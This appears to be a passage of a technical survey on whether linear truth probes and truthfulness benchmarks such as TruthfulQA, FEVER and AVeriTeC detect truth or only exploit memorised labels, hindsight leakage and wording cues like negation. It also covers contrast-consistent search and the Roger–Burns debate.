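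The remedy is an entity-disjoint split, which puts all statements about Paris, for example, in either the training set or the test set. Azaria and Mitchell went further and trained each probe on all topics but one, then tested it on the remaining topic. Servedio and colleagues obtained the 83% on the original dataset by repeating this procedure. Marks and Tegmark split each dataset at random for tests within that dataset, but they also tested probes on different datasets. With the larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, and they can't have learned the translations' labels from statements about numbers. None of these splits changes what the language model saw in pre-training, which may have included every test statement.

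### Evidence from after the outcome

Fact-checking benchmarks are open to another kind of leakage, because the evidence about a claim changes over time. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, define leakage as information that nobody could have known when the claim appeared. It can be parametric, when the model learned about later events during pre-training, or temporal, when a retrieval system gives the model evidence from after the date of the claim. Their example is the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Facebook removed posts saying so in April 2020 and allowed them again in May 2021. A model that judges the claim today may be reasoning from evidence available in 2020, or it may be recalling later events.

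They measured both channels on AVeriTeC, which pairs real claims with fact-checkers' verdicts and evidence from the web, and on QuanTemp++, which contains numerical claims. They kept only claims with a clear verdict, which left 2,795 in AVeriTeC.

For the parametric channel, they asked Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, to judge AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, then asked again with names, places, dates and similar expressions replaced by placeholders. On the 2,554 claims that contained such expressions, accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%. But the share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 42.1% to 13.1%, while the share of false claims that it rejected rose from 84.6% to 93.7%. About 68% of the claims were false, so the gain on false claims offset most of the loss on true ones.

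Masking makes a claim harder to judge even for a reader that has memorised nothing. To estimate this effect, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, which predates 97.5% of the claims. Under masking, the share of true claims that GPT-2-XL recognised rose from 39.4% to 68.6%, while the share that phi-4, a more recent model, recognised fell from 27.7% to 3.9%. Masking also reduced Qwen3-14B's confidence about three times as much on true claims as on false ones, but it shifted GPT-2-XL's confidence almost equally on both. Lu and Setiawan therefore attribute most of the drop to memorised outcomes.

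This is plausible, but GPT-2-XL is a weak control. Its accuracy on the unmasked claims was 60.6%, less than it would have scored by always answering "false", so it had little ability to lose when the claims were masked. The test also cannot distinguish a stored verdict from a stored fact. Qwen3-14B's probability for the claim that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19 fell from 1.00 to 0.00 once placeholders hid the names, but a model would need to see "Russia" whether it had memorised the fact-checkers' verdict or stored the fact itself.

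Measuring the temporal channel required dating the evidence from web addresses, information in the pages and archive records. Only about 40% of the evidence in AVeriTeC could be dated reliably, and 18.8% of those dated items were later than the claim. Qwen3-14B then judged each of 2,513 claims twice, once with only evidence that could be shown to have existed when the claim was made and once with no limit on dates. Its accuracy was 78.2% with the date limit and 84.4% without it, a gain of 6.3 points before rounding. With no evidence, its accuracy was 75.3%.

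Much of that gain reflects missing evidence. For 54% of the claims, no evidence passed the date filter, so the model had nothing to read when the filter was applied. The gain was 9.0 points for these claims and 3.1 points for the others. Lu and Setiawan treat 3.1 points as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, since their filter also removed earlier evidence that they couldn't date. On QuanTemp++ the gain was 0.05 points, probably because about 91% of the evidence shown without a date limit would have passed the filter anyway.

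They also tried to remove knowledge of outcomes from a small classifier trained on Qwen3-14B's hidden states. A training penalty meant to do this had little effect. Compressing the classifier's internal representation from eight numbers to one worked better. The share of variation in the outcome descriptions that the representation explained, beyond what the evidence explained, fell from 0.168 to 0.029. However, macro-F1, which weights both labels equally, also fell, from 0.607 to 0.512. Because 41% of the outcome descriptions contained words that indicated a verdict or a negation, some of the measured leakage was information about the label, which the classifier needs to classify correctly.

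### Tests that separate the explanations

A classifier that relies on labels memorised with the exact text of statements should fail when those statements are reworded. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that, across five model architectures, an "honesty direction" fitted to TruthfulQA questions had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original wording but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, where 0.5 is chance. The direction had evidently captured something about those particular questions. But the model may still hold the information in a form that the direction misses.

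Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, addressed this by training new probes on the altered statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order, negated statements and translated them into French and Spanish. They used perplexity to measure how far each version was from familiar text, and checked this measure against word-sequence counts in the public training data of one model family. For Llama 3.1 8B, two kinds of probe and the model's own true-or-false answers all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, about as steeply on questions the model answered correctly as on the full set.

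This pattern fits stored labels and statement probability, but it doesn't rule out stored facts, because a model may fail to retrieve a stored fact about Paris when the sentence is full of typos. Two other results are harder to explain by familiarity. Translation made statements much harder to classify without measurably raising perplexity, and topics with more familiar wording were not reliably more robust. Negation barely affected the non-linear probe, but this doesn't rule out statement probability, because a probe retrained on negated sentences can learn to classify improbable ones as true.

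A model that relies on stored facts should score at chance on statements about entities it has never encountered, so a high score would point to leakage or to cues in the wording. Failure would not be evidence that the model doesn't rely on stored facts. A probe's confidence can also be informative. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes with only two labels often confidently classified statements as true or false when the correct label was "neither", which suggests that they had found an imperfect proxy for truth.

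A model cannot have seen a claim first made after its training cutoff, but the facts that settle the claim may predate the cutoff. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, compared AVeriTeC, whose latest claim dates from October 2020, with 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. They asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, then compared its evidence with that in a professional fact-checker's article. They flagged a claim as potentially contaminated for a model if the two sets of evidence were similar enough on three measures.

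The newer claims showed less contamination for every model, but between 17.09% and 29.30% still met the criterion. One of these dated from December 2025 but described an event from 2022, when an English town cancelled a fireworks display so that a walrus could sleep. When the models fact-checked the claims with access to web search, their macro-F1 was 2.22 to 11.34 points higher on the flagged claims than on the others. The flags are imperfect, since two of the similarity measures agreed with human judgements on only 75.6% and 82.2% of a sample. Two of the models also have no published training cutoff, so their training data may include some of the claims themselves.

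Researchers can control a model's exposure to a benchmark instead of guessing what was in its training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on data that included items from TruthfulQA or MMLU (a general knowledge test) one, three or five times with clean counterparts. Each clean counterpart was fine-tuned on the same number of examples, without those items. The difference between the two models measures the effect of the added leakage, even if the benchmark was already in their pre-training data.

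Invented facts would allow a cleaner test of what the model has stored. A researcher could fine-tune a model on sentences saying that a fictional town lies in a fictional country, without any truth labels, then test it with paraphrases, negations and false alternatives. The training text could also repeat a falsehood about another town in many unreliable sources and correct it once in a reliable one, so that the false claim is more frequent than the true one. Success would rule out leakage from pre-training, but the model might still have learned associations between names, and fine-tuning on a few invented sentences may not store facts the way pre-training does.

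### The reply that stored facts are knowledge

One could object that relying on memory is not a defect. People know that Paris is in France because they read or heard it and remembered it, and nobody could work it out from the meaning of the words. Servedio and colleagues similarly write that a model can assess a fact only if it has encountered it before. If a truth test excluded everything a model had learned, it would therefore cover almost nothing the model could know.

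This reply is right about stored facts, but it doesn't apply to stored labels. Someone can memorise the answer key to a geography quiz without knowing any geography. Statement probability is a less clear case, because a high probability for "France" after "The city of Paris is in" may result from the model having stored the fact. If it has, it should also treat "The city of Paris is not in France" as false and an unusual paraphrase as true. If it has learned only which words tend to follow which, whether it treats a statement as true should depend on the wording. Evidence that a model has memorised statements doesn't show that it has done nothing more. In one toy model, truth encoding develops after memorisation.

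The reply also affects how to read the contamination figures. He and colleagues count a claim as contaminated if the model already has the knowledge that human fact-checkers used, which makes sense for testing a system meant to search for evidence. One claim they flagged was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. The models' articles could refute it by combining his birth in 2006 with the rule that senators must be at least 30. If a model reaches its verdict this way, it is comparing a new statement with stored facts, and the "contamination" is evidence that it can evaluate truth.

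## Surface features that go with the truth label

A classifier can also score well without memorising any labels or facts if the true and false statements in a test are worded differently. Such differences arise easily because somebody has to produce the false statements. To make a false version of "Aristotle spent time in Athens", an annotator may simply write that he did not. A language model asked for a wrong answer may write a full sentence where the correct answer is a single name. A classifier trained on such data can learn that negated or long answers tend to be false, much like the imaginary classifier that reads only "not".

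### Hiding part of the input

A *partial-input baseline* measures how well such traces predict the label. A researcher hides the part of the input that a classifier should need, trains the classifier on the rest and tests it on new examples. If the classifier does much better than chance, something in the remaining input correlates with the label. Researchers first used the method on natural language inference, where a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis, but classifiers trained only on hypotheses do better than chance on several datasets, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) notes.

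FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, has the same weakness. Each claim comes with evidence that supports it, refutes it or leaves it open. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always giving the most common label. A leading system that read the evidence scored only about 8 points higher than BERT.

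To find the traces, they ranked two-word phrases by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log(p(l | w) / p(l)).

The value is high when a phrase w is common and the label l is much more likely than usual in claims that contain it. For the label "refuted", the top phrases included "did not", "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to". In the development data, 90% of the occurrences of "did not" and 96% of those of "yet to" were in refuted claims. Schuster and colleagues attribute this to the annotators, who altered claims to make them false.

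The claim-only BERT might instead have used facts from its pre-training text, which included Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues therefore trained a simpler claim-only classifier, which scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones. Whatever knowledge the learned vectors held thus added about 3 points. Word vectors hold far less factual knowledge than a large language model does, so knowledge could account for more of a stronger classifier's score. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, reached 79.1% from the claim alone when the only labels were "supported" and "refuted", against 92.2% with the evidence.

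### Six features of an answer

In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, some wrong answers paraphrased one another, so a test-taker could pick the odd one out. TurnTrout (2025) reported in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the question. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one correct and one incorrect answer. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, they selected the incorrect answers by hand and kept them similar to the correct ones in format and length where possible.

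Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested whether wording still separates the two. The revised version has 790 pairs, or 1,580 answers. For each answer they recorded six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges, with words such as "probably" or "often"
- how many words it has
- the average length of its words
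- the ratio of distinct words to all words

Namjoo and colleagues gave these numbers to a logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe. It labels each answer without access to the question or the other answer. They trained it on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had served as the test set. They always kept both answers to a question on the same side of the split.

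Its accuracy was 68.9% and its AUROC was 0.715. Repeating the procedure with labels swapped at random within pairs gave an average AUROC of 0.497, so the result is far outside what chance produces.

Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing the negation count lowers accuracy to 62.5% and the AUROC to 0.641, and removing both negation features lowers them to 58.2% and 0.592. Removing hedging lowers accuracy by about one point. Removing the word count lowers it even less, since true and false answers have similar average lengths (9.4 and 8.6 words). The creators' effort to match lengths evidently worked better than their effort to match format.

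According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 68.9% is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard. We can learn little about those models from this comparison, because they had to answer questions that invite a common mistake, whereas the classifier had been trained on hundreds of labelled answers from the same benchmark.

### Length in HaluEval and MedHallu

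Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks. The worst was HaluEval QA, where the features reached an AUROC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4%. HaluEval QA pairs correct answers with "hallucinated" ones that a language model wrote. The false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, so a classifier can do well by learning little more than that long answers are false. Without the features that describe length and regularity, the AUROC drops to 0.544. The flaw carries over to HaluBench, a later benchmark that takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA. On those items, the six features reach an AUROC of 0.971.

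MedHallu pairs conclusions from medical research with hallucinated answers, also written by a model. Surface features separate the two with an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.710 for word count alone, so the false answers differ in more than length. The same features barely beat chance on BoolQ (0.525) and PIQA (0.509), two question-answering benchmarks.

Ranking by accuracy would have given the wrong order here. The classifier is 75% accurate on OpenBookQA, but three quarters of the dataset's answers are wrong, so labeling every answer false would be just as accurate. The classifier's AUROC is 0.542, where chance is 0.5.

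A low score in this audit doesn't show that a dataset is free of surface cues. FEVER gets an AUROC of only 0.578 and an accuracy of 54.8%, although RoBERTa reached 79.1% from FEVER claims alone. RoBERTa's knowledge may explain some of that gap, but some of it arises because the audit's list of negations includes "not" and "never" but omits "yet to", "refused to" and "failed to", which are among FEVER's strongest cues. Namjoo and colleagues designed the list for TruthfulQA, and it seems complete for that dataset, since adding 13 more words, including "unable" and "without", hardly changed the AUROC.

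### Pruning the pairs

Namjoo and colleagues also propose an algorithm, Audit-Prune, that removes the pairs which contribute most to the pattern. It works as follows.

1. Fit the six-feature classifier to all the pairs still in the dataset.
2. Give each pair a score for how strongly it reinforces the pattern that the classifier relies on.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, then refit the classifier and recalculate everything.
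4. Repeat until the cross-validated AUROC is at or below a chosen threshold.
5. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any whose return keeps the AUROC at or below the threshold, until no more will fit.

The score of pair i is

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δz_{i,f}|, summed over the features f for which Δz_{i,f} and Δz̄_f have the same sign.

Here Δz_{i,f} is the true answer's value for feature f minus the false answer's, in standard deviations. Δz̄_f is the corresponding difference between the averages for all true and all false answers, and β_f is the classifier's weight for feature f. A feature adds nothing for a pair when Δz_{i,f} and Δz̄_f have opposite signs.

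An invented example is the question "Can a swallowed cherry stone sprout inside you?", with the true answer "No, stones pass through you" and the false answer "A cherry tree will start to grow in your stomach". The weights and standard deviations used for the table are also invented, and the example assumes that true answers in the dataset have higher averages than false ones on all six features.

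| Feature | True answer | False answer | Gap in standard deviations | Weight | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with a negation | 1 | 0 | +2.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Number of negations | 1 | 0 | +2.0 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Hedging rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Number of words | 5 | 10 | −1.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average word length | 4.4 | 3.9 | +1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Share of distinct words | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

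The pair scores 2.15, almost all from negation. Word count adds nothing because the true answer is shorter. A pair with "not" only in the false answer would score nothing for negation and would probably stay in the dataset. The algorithm therefore keeps many negations but spreads them more evenly between true and false answers.

With a threshold of 0.53, Audit-Prune kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that it had removed and then restored. On the kept pairs, the six-feature classifier has an accuracy of 52.2% and an AUROC of 0.528. The AUROC is not independent confirmation, because the algorithm selected the pairs to produce it. Removing pairs in a fixed order, without recalculating, never brought the AUROC below 0.583.

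The share of questions cut varied by topic. All 6 questions on misinformation and 78 of the 100 on general misconceptions were kept, but only 6 of the 22 on superstitions and 3 of the 16 on nutrition.

Namjoo and colleagues then ranked 14 openly available models by their accuracy on the 476 pairs and on the full set. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings) was 0.915, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 0.99. When they instead selected 476 pairs at random, the correlation averaged 0.961 over 50 selections, and in 8% of them it was lower than after pruning. The change in ranking after pruning could therefore be largely due to having fewer questions.

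This doesn't show that the models ignored the cue. A rank correlation doesn't detect changes that all models share. If each model lost ten points on the pruned pairs, the ranking would stay the same. The scores could also fall because pruning changed the mix of topics, even if the models ignored the cue. Comparing each model's score on the pruned pairs with its score on random pairs from the same topics would be more informative.

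### Wording or knowledge

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) got a much higher score without the question. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on half of the revised TruthfulQA, showing it only the two answers to each question. On the other half, it chose the correct answer 83% of the time.

Part of that score probably reflects knowledge. Success on partial input reveals a surface cue only if that input shouldn't be enough to determine the label, and in TruthfulQA the answer alone often is enough. "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is false whatever the question was, and a model that labels it false because it knows this has classified it as intended. Some methods discard test items that language models can answer from the options alone, but Namjoo and colleagues write that on truthfulness pairs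 such success largely reflects world knowledge. Their six features avoid this problem because features such as the number of negations in an answer can be measured without knowing any facts about its subject.

The 14-point gap between 68.9 and 83 doesn't necessarily reflect knowledge, because the two classifiers had different tasks. Qwen3-4B saw both answers and chose between them, which is easier than labelling each answer by itself. It could also have learned habits of wording too subtle for six numbers to capture.

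Two of Chandak and colleagues' other results suggest that wording matters a good deal. DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model, did about as well on TruthfulQA as Qwen3-4B, although it presumably knows less. On MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten options and chance is 10%, Qwen3-4B scored 23% when prompted with only the options and 41% after fine-tuning on them. Fine-tuning on options is a poor way to teach a model physics or law, so most of the 18-point gain probably comes from patterns in how people and models write options. For example, in one question about entropy, nine of the options end in "J/K" and the correct one is 0, with no unit.

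The control that Schuster and colleagues used on FEVER could narrow this down. A classifier that started from random parameters would have only the knowledge it learned from the training half. But with only about 395 pairs, it might also fail to learn many of the wording cues.

### Whether a given model uses the cue

A partial-input baseline shows that a dataset contains a cue that a classifier could use to score well. A different model that scores well on the same data may have done so by other means. Chandak and colleagues say of their own results that a model that sees the question needn't exploit the shortcut.

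Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether models rely on such cues in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took inference problems that a classifier had labelled correctly from only part of the input. They then edited the context so that a different label became correct, and left the sentence containing the cue unchanged. A model that relied on the cue would have kept its old answer. RoBERTa models trained on the full input mostly used the new context, even though their training data was full of such cues. The later *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* covers more tasks and includes models that learn from examples in a prompt. It finds that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

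TruthfulQA's creators offer some evidence that models weren't exploiting the flaw in the older version. They argue that if the extra wrong answers had helped, capable models should have scored higher with many options than with two, but nearly all scored higher with two. This evidence is weaker than it looks because guessing gets 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or more, so scores should be higher with two even if the extra options help somewhat. The argument also doesn't cover negation, which remains in the new version.

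The correct answers in TruthfulQA also contain negations for a legitimate reason. The questions ask about misconceptions, so the correct reply is often "no" or "nothing happens", as Namjoo and colleagues concede. A model that has learned that swallowed seeds don't sprout will pick the answer with the negation even if it has no general bias towards negations. Removing such pairs may make the test less representative of the falsehoods people actually believe, which would explain why so few superstitions remained. But this reasoning defends only the model's answers, not a classifier that has learned to count negations, since that classifier would also label "No, Paris is not in France" as true.

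### Reversing the cue

Reversing the cue while keeping the truth of each answer fixed can show how far a model follows the cue rather than the truth, as with the rule that reads only "not". As a simplification, suppose a model follows the cue in a share c of the pairs and picks the true answer with probability t in the rest. Its accuracy is c + (1 − c)t on pairs where the cue favours the true answer and (1 − c)t on pairs where it favours the false one, so the difference is c. A model that scores 95% on the first kind and 65% on the second would be following the cue in 30% of pairs and choosing correctly in about 93% of the rest. A model that scores 80% on both has the same average but wouldn't be using the cue at all.

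Schuster and colleagues did something close to this with FEVER. For each claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence about a contrary fact. Matching each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs. Each claim is supported once and refuted once, so no classifier can beat 50% from the claims alone. BERT, now with access to the evidence, scored 86.2% on the ordinary pairs and 58.3% on the new test. The drop suggests that it had relied heavily on the claims. Some of the drop may also be because much of the new evidence is fictional. A model that has learned that Tim Roth is English could misclassify a claim when the evidence describes him as American. When Schuster and colleagues reweighted the training data so that the giveaway phrases no longer predicted a label, BERT's score on the new test rose only to 61.6%.

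Namjoo and colleagues built a test of 131 answer pairs that reverses TruthfulQA's cues. The false answer opens with a negation, hedges and is longer, while the true answer is a short, flat assertion. For a question about juice cleanses, for example, the true answer is "Healthy organs eliminate toxins continuously without special diets", and the false one begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the pairs, a second model screened them, and the researchers checked them against sources.

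They then trained a linear classifier, in effect a truth probe, on each of nine existing models' internal representations of the TruthfulQA answers. The table shows accuracy on the reversed pairs for the five models where pruning the training data made a significant difference, and for the classifier that uses only the six features. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Source of the representation | Trained on all 790 pairs | Trained on 476 random pairs | Trained on the 476 pruned pairs |
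|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| BGE-large | 34.4% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Six features only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The probe on Llama-3.2-3B scored the false answer higher in almost three quarters of the pairs, which is hard to explain unless it had learned to associate truth with the wording of TruthfulQA's true answers. The random selections rule out the smaller training set as the reason for the improvement. Pruning the cue from the training data corrected this systematic error, but the probe was still no better than chance. The probes on SmolLM2-1.7B and ModernBERT-base were above chance after pruning, so they had learned something else that goes with truth.

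Many of the reversed answers are awkwardly worded, and a screening model flagged 40 of the 111 as having changed the claim they were supposed to restate. The researchers kept those 40 after checking that the labels were right. Awkward wording might cause a probe to make errors, but it is unlikely to make the probe classify false answers as true so consistently.

The same model wrote a comparison set of 131 pairs without instructions to reverse the cues. This set was less neutral than intended, since the six-feature classifier, trained on the pruned pairs, scored 67.9% on it, slightly higher than any of the nine probes. Accuracy in the sixties on these pairs is therefore not evidence that a probe detects truth.

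All of this applies to classifiers trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers. A model that answers a prompt has had no such training, unless the benchmark leaked into its data, so it would be misled in the same way only if it generally preferred negated or hedged answers. The same reversed pairs can test for this preference if the model itself chooses between the answers.

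## What probes find in a model's hidden states

A probe trained on TruthfulQA's answers can learn how true answers are worded and mistake false answers with similar wording for true ones. Probes trained on simpler statements, such as those about cities or chemical elements, may find something closer to truth. To test whether probes detect truth, researchers have varied the statements, the layer and the training method. Probes that score almost perfectly in one setting often fail in another.

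### Training a linear probe

In the formula for a linear probe, the truth direction w has one weight for each number in the hidden state, which makes 4,096 weights for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

p = σ(w · (h − μ)).

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false. A confident wrong answer adds a lot to the loss, and a confident right one adds almost nothing. Poulis and colleagues take 1,000 training steps, penalise large weights and train a separate probe for each layer. A simpler method involves no optimisation and sets w to the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

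Poulis and colleagues train the probe on 1,116 statements about cities and test it on another 478. Only the test score is informative, because the probe has more weights than there are training statements and can almost always reproduce the training labels, even random ones.

### What a probe has to beat

Chance is often too easy a baseline for judging a probe's held-out score of 90%. An untrained probe with random weights is a better one. If true and false statements lie far apart in the hidden states, many directions separate them to some extent, so a random direction may do fairly well.

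Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. To measure the skill, they use control tasks. A researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies this to part-of-speech tags, because a probe can learn that "walk" is a verb without learning anything about its role in a sentence. The random labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe that predicts them on new text must have memorised which word has which label. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

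selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the control as random labels for inputs. But if each statement had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new statements, and selectivity would only measure how far the probe's accuracy on the real labels was above chance. A useful control for a truth probe might give each city a random label and apply it to every statement about that city.

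A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, so the control probes could still exploit position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B. A researcher could similarly test a truth probe by shuffling labels only among statements with the same wording pattern.

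*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Marks and Tegmark's truth probes with classifiers that use only the words of a statement. Wording can't explain the probes' transfer from comparisons of numbers to Spanish translations, where the word-based classifier was 49% accurate and the probes on models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters both reached 97%. But when the training statements used "larger than" and the test statements used "smaller than", the word-based classifier got every test statement wrong, presumably because a sentence that begins with a large number is usually true in the training set and false in the test set. The probe on the smaller model was only 7% accurate, so it seems to have learned much the same rule. The probe on the larger model was 55% accurate.

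In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell tested probes, which were small neural networks with three hidden layers, on topics left out of the probes' training. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model with 60 layers. Excluding cities and capitals, which overlapped, accuracy was between 69% and 83%. They kept the best of ten probes for each test, which probably raised these figures a little.

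### Contrast-consistent search

Supervised probes need labels, and nobody can supply them for questions that no human can answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs none, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. For each question, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No". The probe assigns them the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

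L = (1/n) Σ [(1 − pᵢ⁺ − pᵢ⁻)² + min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)²].

The first term of the loss is the squared difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities. A probe that always output 0.5 would make this term zero, so the loss also includes the square of the smaller probability. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The lowest loss a probe can get with a constant output is 0.2, by always outputting 0.4.

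A probe could reach a loss of zero by detecting only whether the text answers "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average hidden state of the "Yes" texts from the hidden state of each "Yes" text, do the same for the "No" texts, and rescale both groups. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this removes the most prominent difference between the texts, and that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

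The loss is also the same for a probe and its exact reverse. Researchers therefore flip all of a probe's answers if it scores below 50%, so its reported accuracy is never lower than that.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80% and slightly better than those of the models' own answers. Accuracy varied by model, from 84.8% for UnifiedQA, which was built on Google's T5 architecture and trained to answer questions, to 62.1% for GPT-J, an ordinary next-token predictor.

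When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on simple statements and their negations, the probes had a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. One probe, with a loss of 0.003 and an accuracy of 57%, had an average output of 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, so it had learned to detect negation despite the normalisation. This probe had a hidden layer, which can pick up differences that remain after the averages are subtracted, but Levinstein and Herrmann say their other set-ups gave similar results.

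They also argue that better normalisation wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Requiring a probe to give a sentence and its negation opposite values rules out some alternatives to truth, but many other properties meet that requirement. For example, a probe that tracked what most people believe would usually meet it too.

### Roger's tests and Burns's replies

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger re-examined CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, which suggests that the method finds something the datasets share. However, probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets.

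In a reply to the post, Collin Burns agreed that future work should use random probes as a baseline, but doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets. He also objected to Roger calling the improvement modest, because going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%.

Roger then used CCS to find 20 directions, each orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly; on UnifiedQA, removing the original direction lowered average accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there were many truth-like features and that it might be hard to tell which one corresponds to the model's beliefs.

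Burns replied that 20 directions need not be 20 different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many planes can divide them, and each plane has its own direction. Roger's own toy example, in which every number in the hidden state is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, supports this. Any one of those numbers is enough to classify the statements perfectly, and the corresponding directions are all orthogonal, but they carry the same information.

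Another of Roger's experiments removed a single direction d, the difference between the class means scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − (h · d) d.

The removal gave true and false statements the same average hidden state, and both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. Any linear score then has the same average for both groups, so a linear probe usually has little left to use. One commenter got the same result with artificial data containing two separately informative features. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many truth-like features there are, although Burns took it as a sign that there was functionally only one.

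CCS was also fragile. Its loss on new examples was sometimes higher than the 0.2 that a constant output achieves, because the probe confidently marked both answers to a question true or both false. Burns considered this less important, since researchers can include the questions they care about when training an unsupervised method. On GPT-J's last layer, adding "That's right!" after the answer greatly reduced CCS's accuracy but not a supervised probe's. Using the hidden state from eight layers earlier reduced this problem. Burns agreed with Roger that nobody yet knew whether the feature corresponded to a model's beliefs, and doubted that the models of the time had beliefs in any deep sense.

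### Why probes reverse on negated statements

The problem with negation also affects probes trained on labels. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on scientific facts from a topic outside the training data. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on the facts but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative statements.

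Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. Leaving out noise, they model the hidden state as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the average for statements on the same topic and of the same form. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The contribution of t_P reverses when the sentence contains "not".

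Among affirmative statements, true and false ones differ by 2(t_G + t_P). Among negated statements, they differ by 2(t_G − t_P). A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements therefore points along t_G + t_P, and the separation it achieves on negated ones is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe also works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements is at chance, and if t_P is longer, it systematically gives the wrong answers. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

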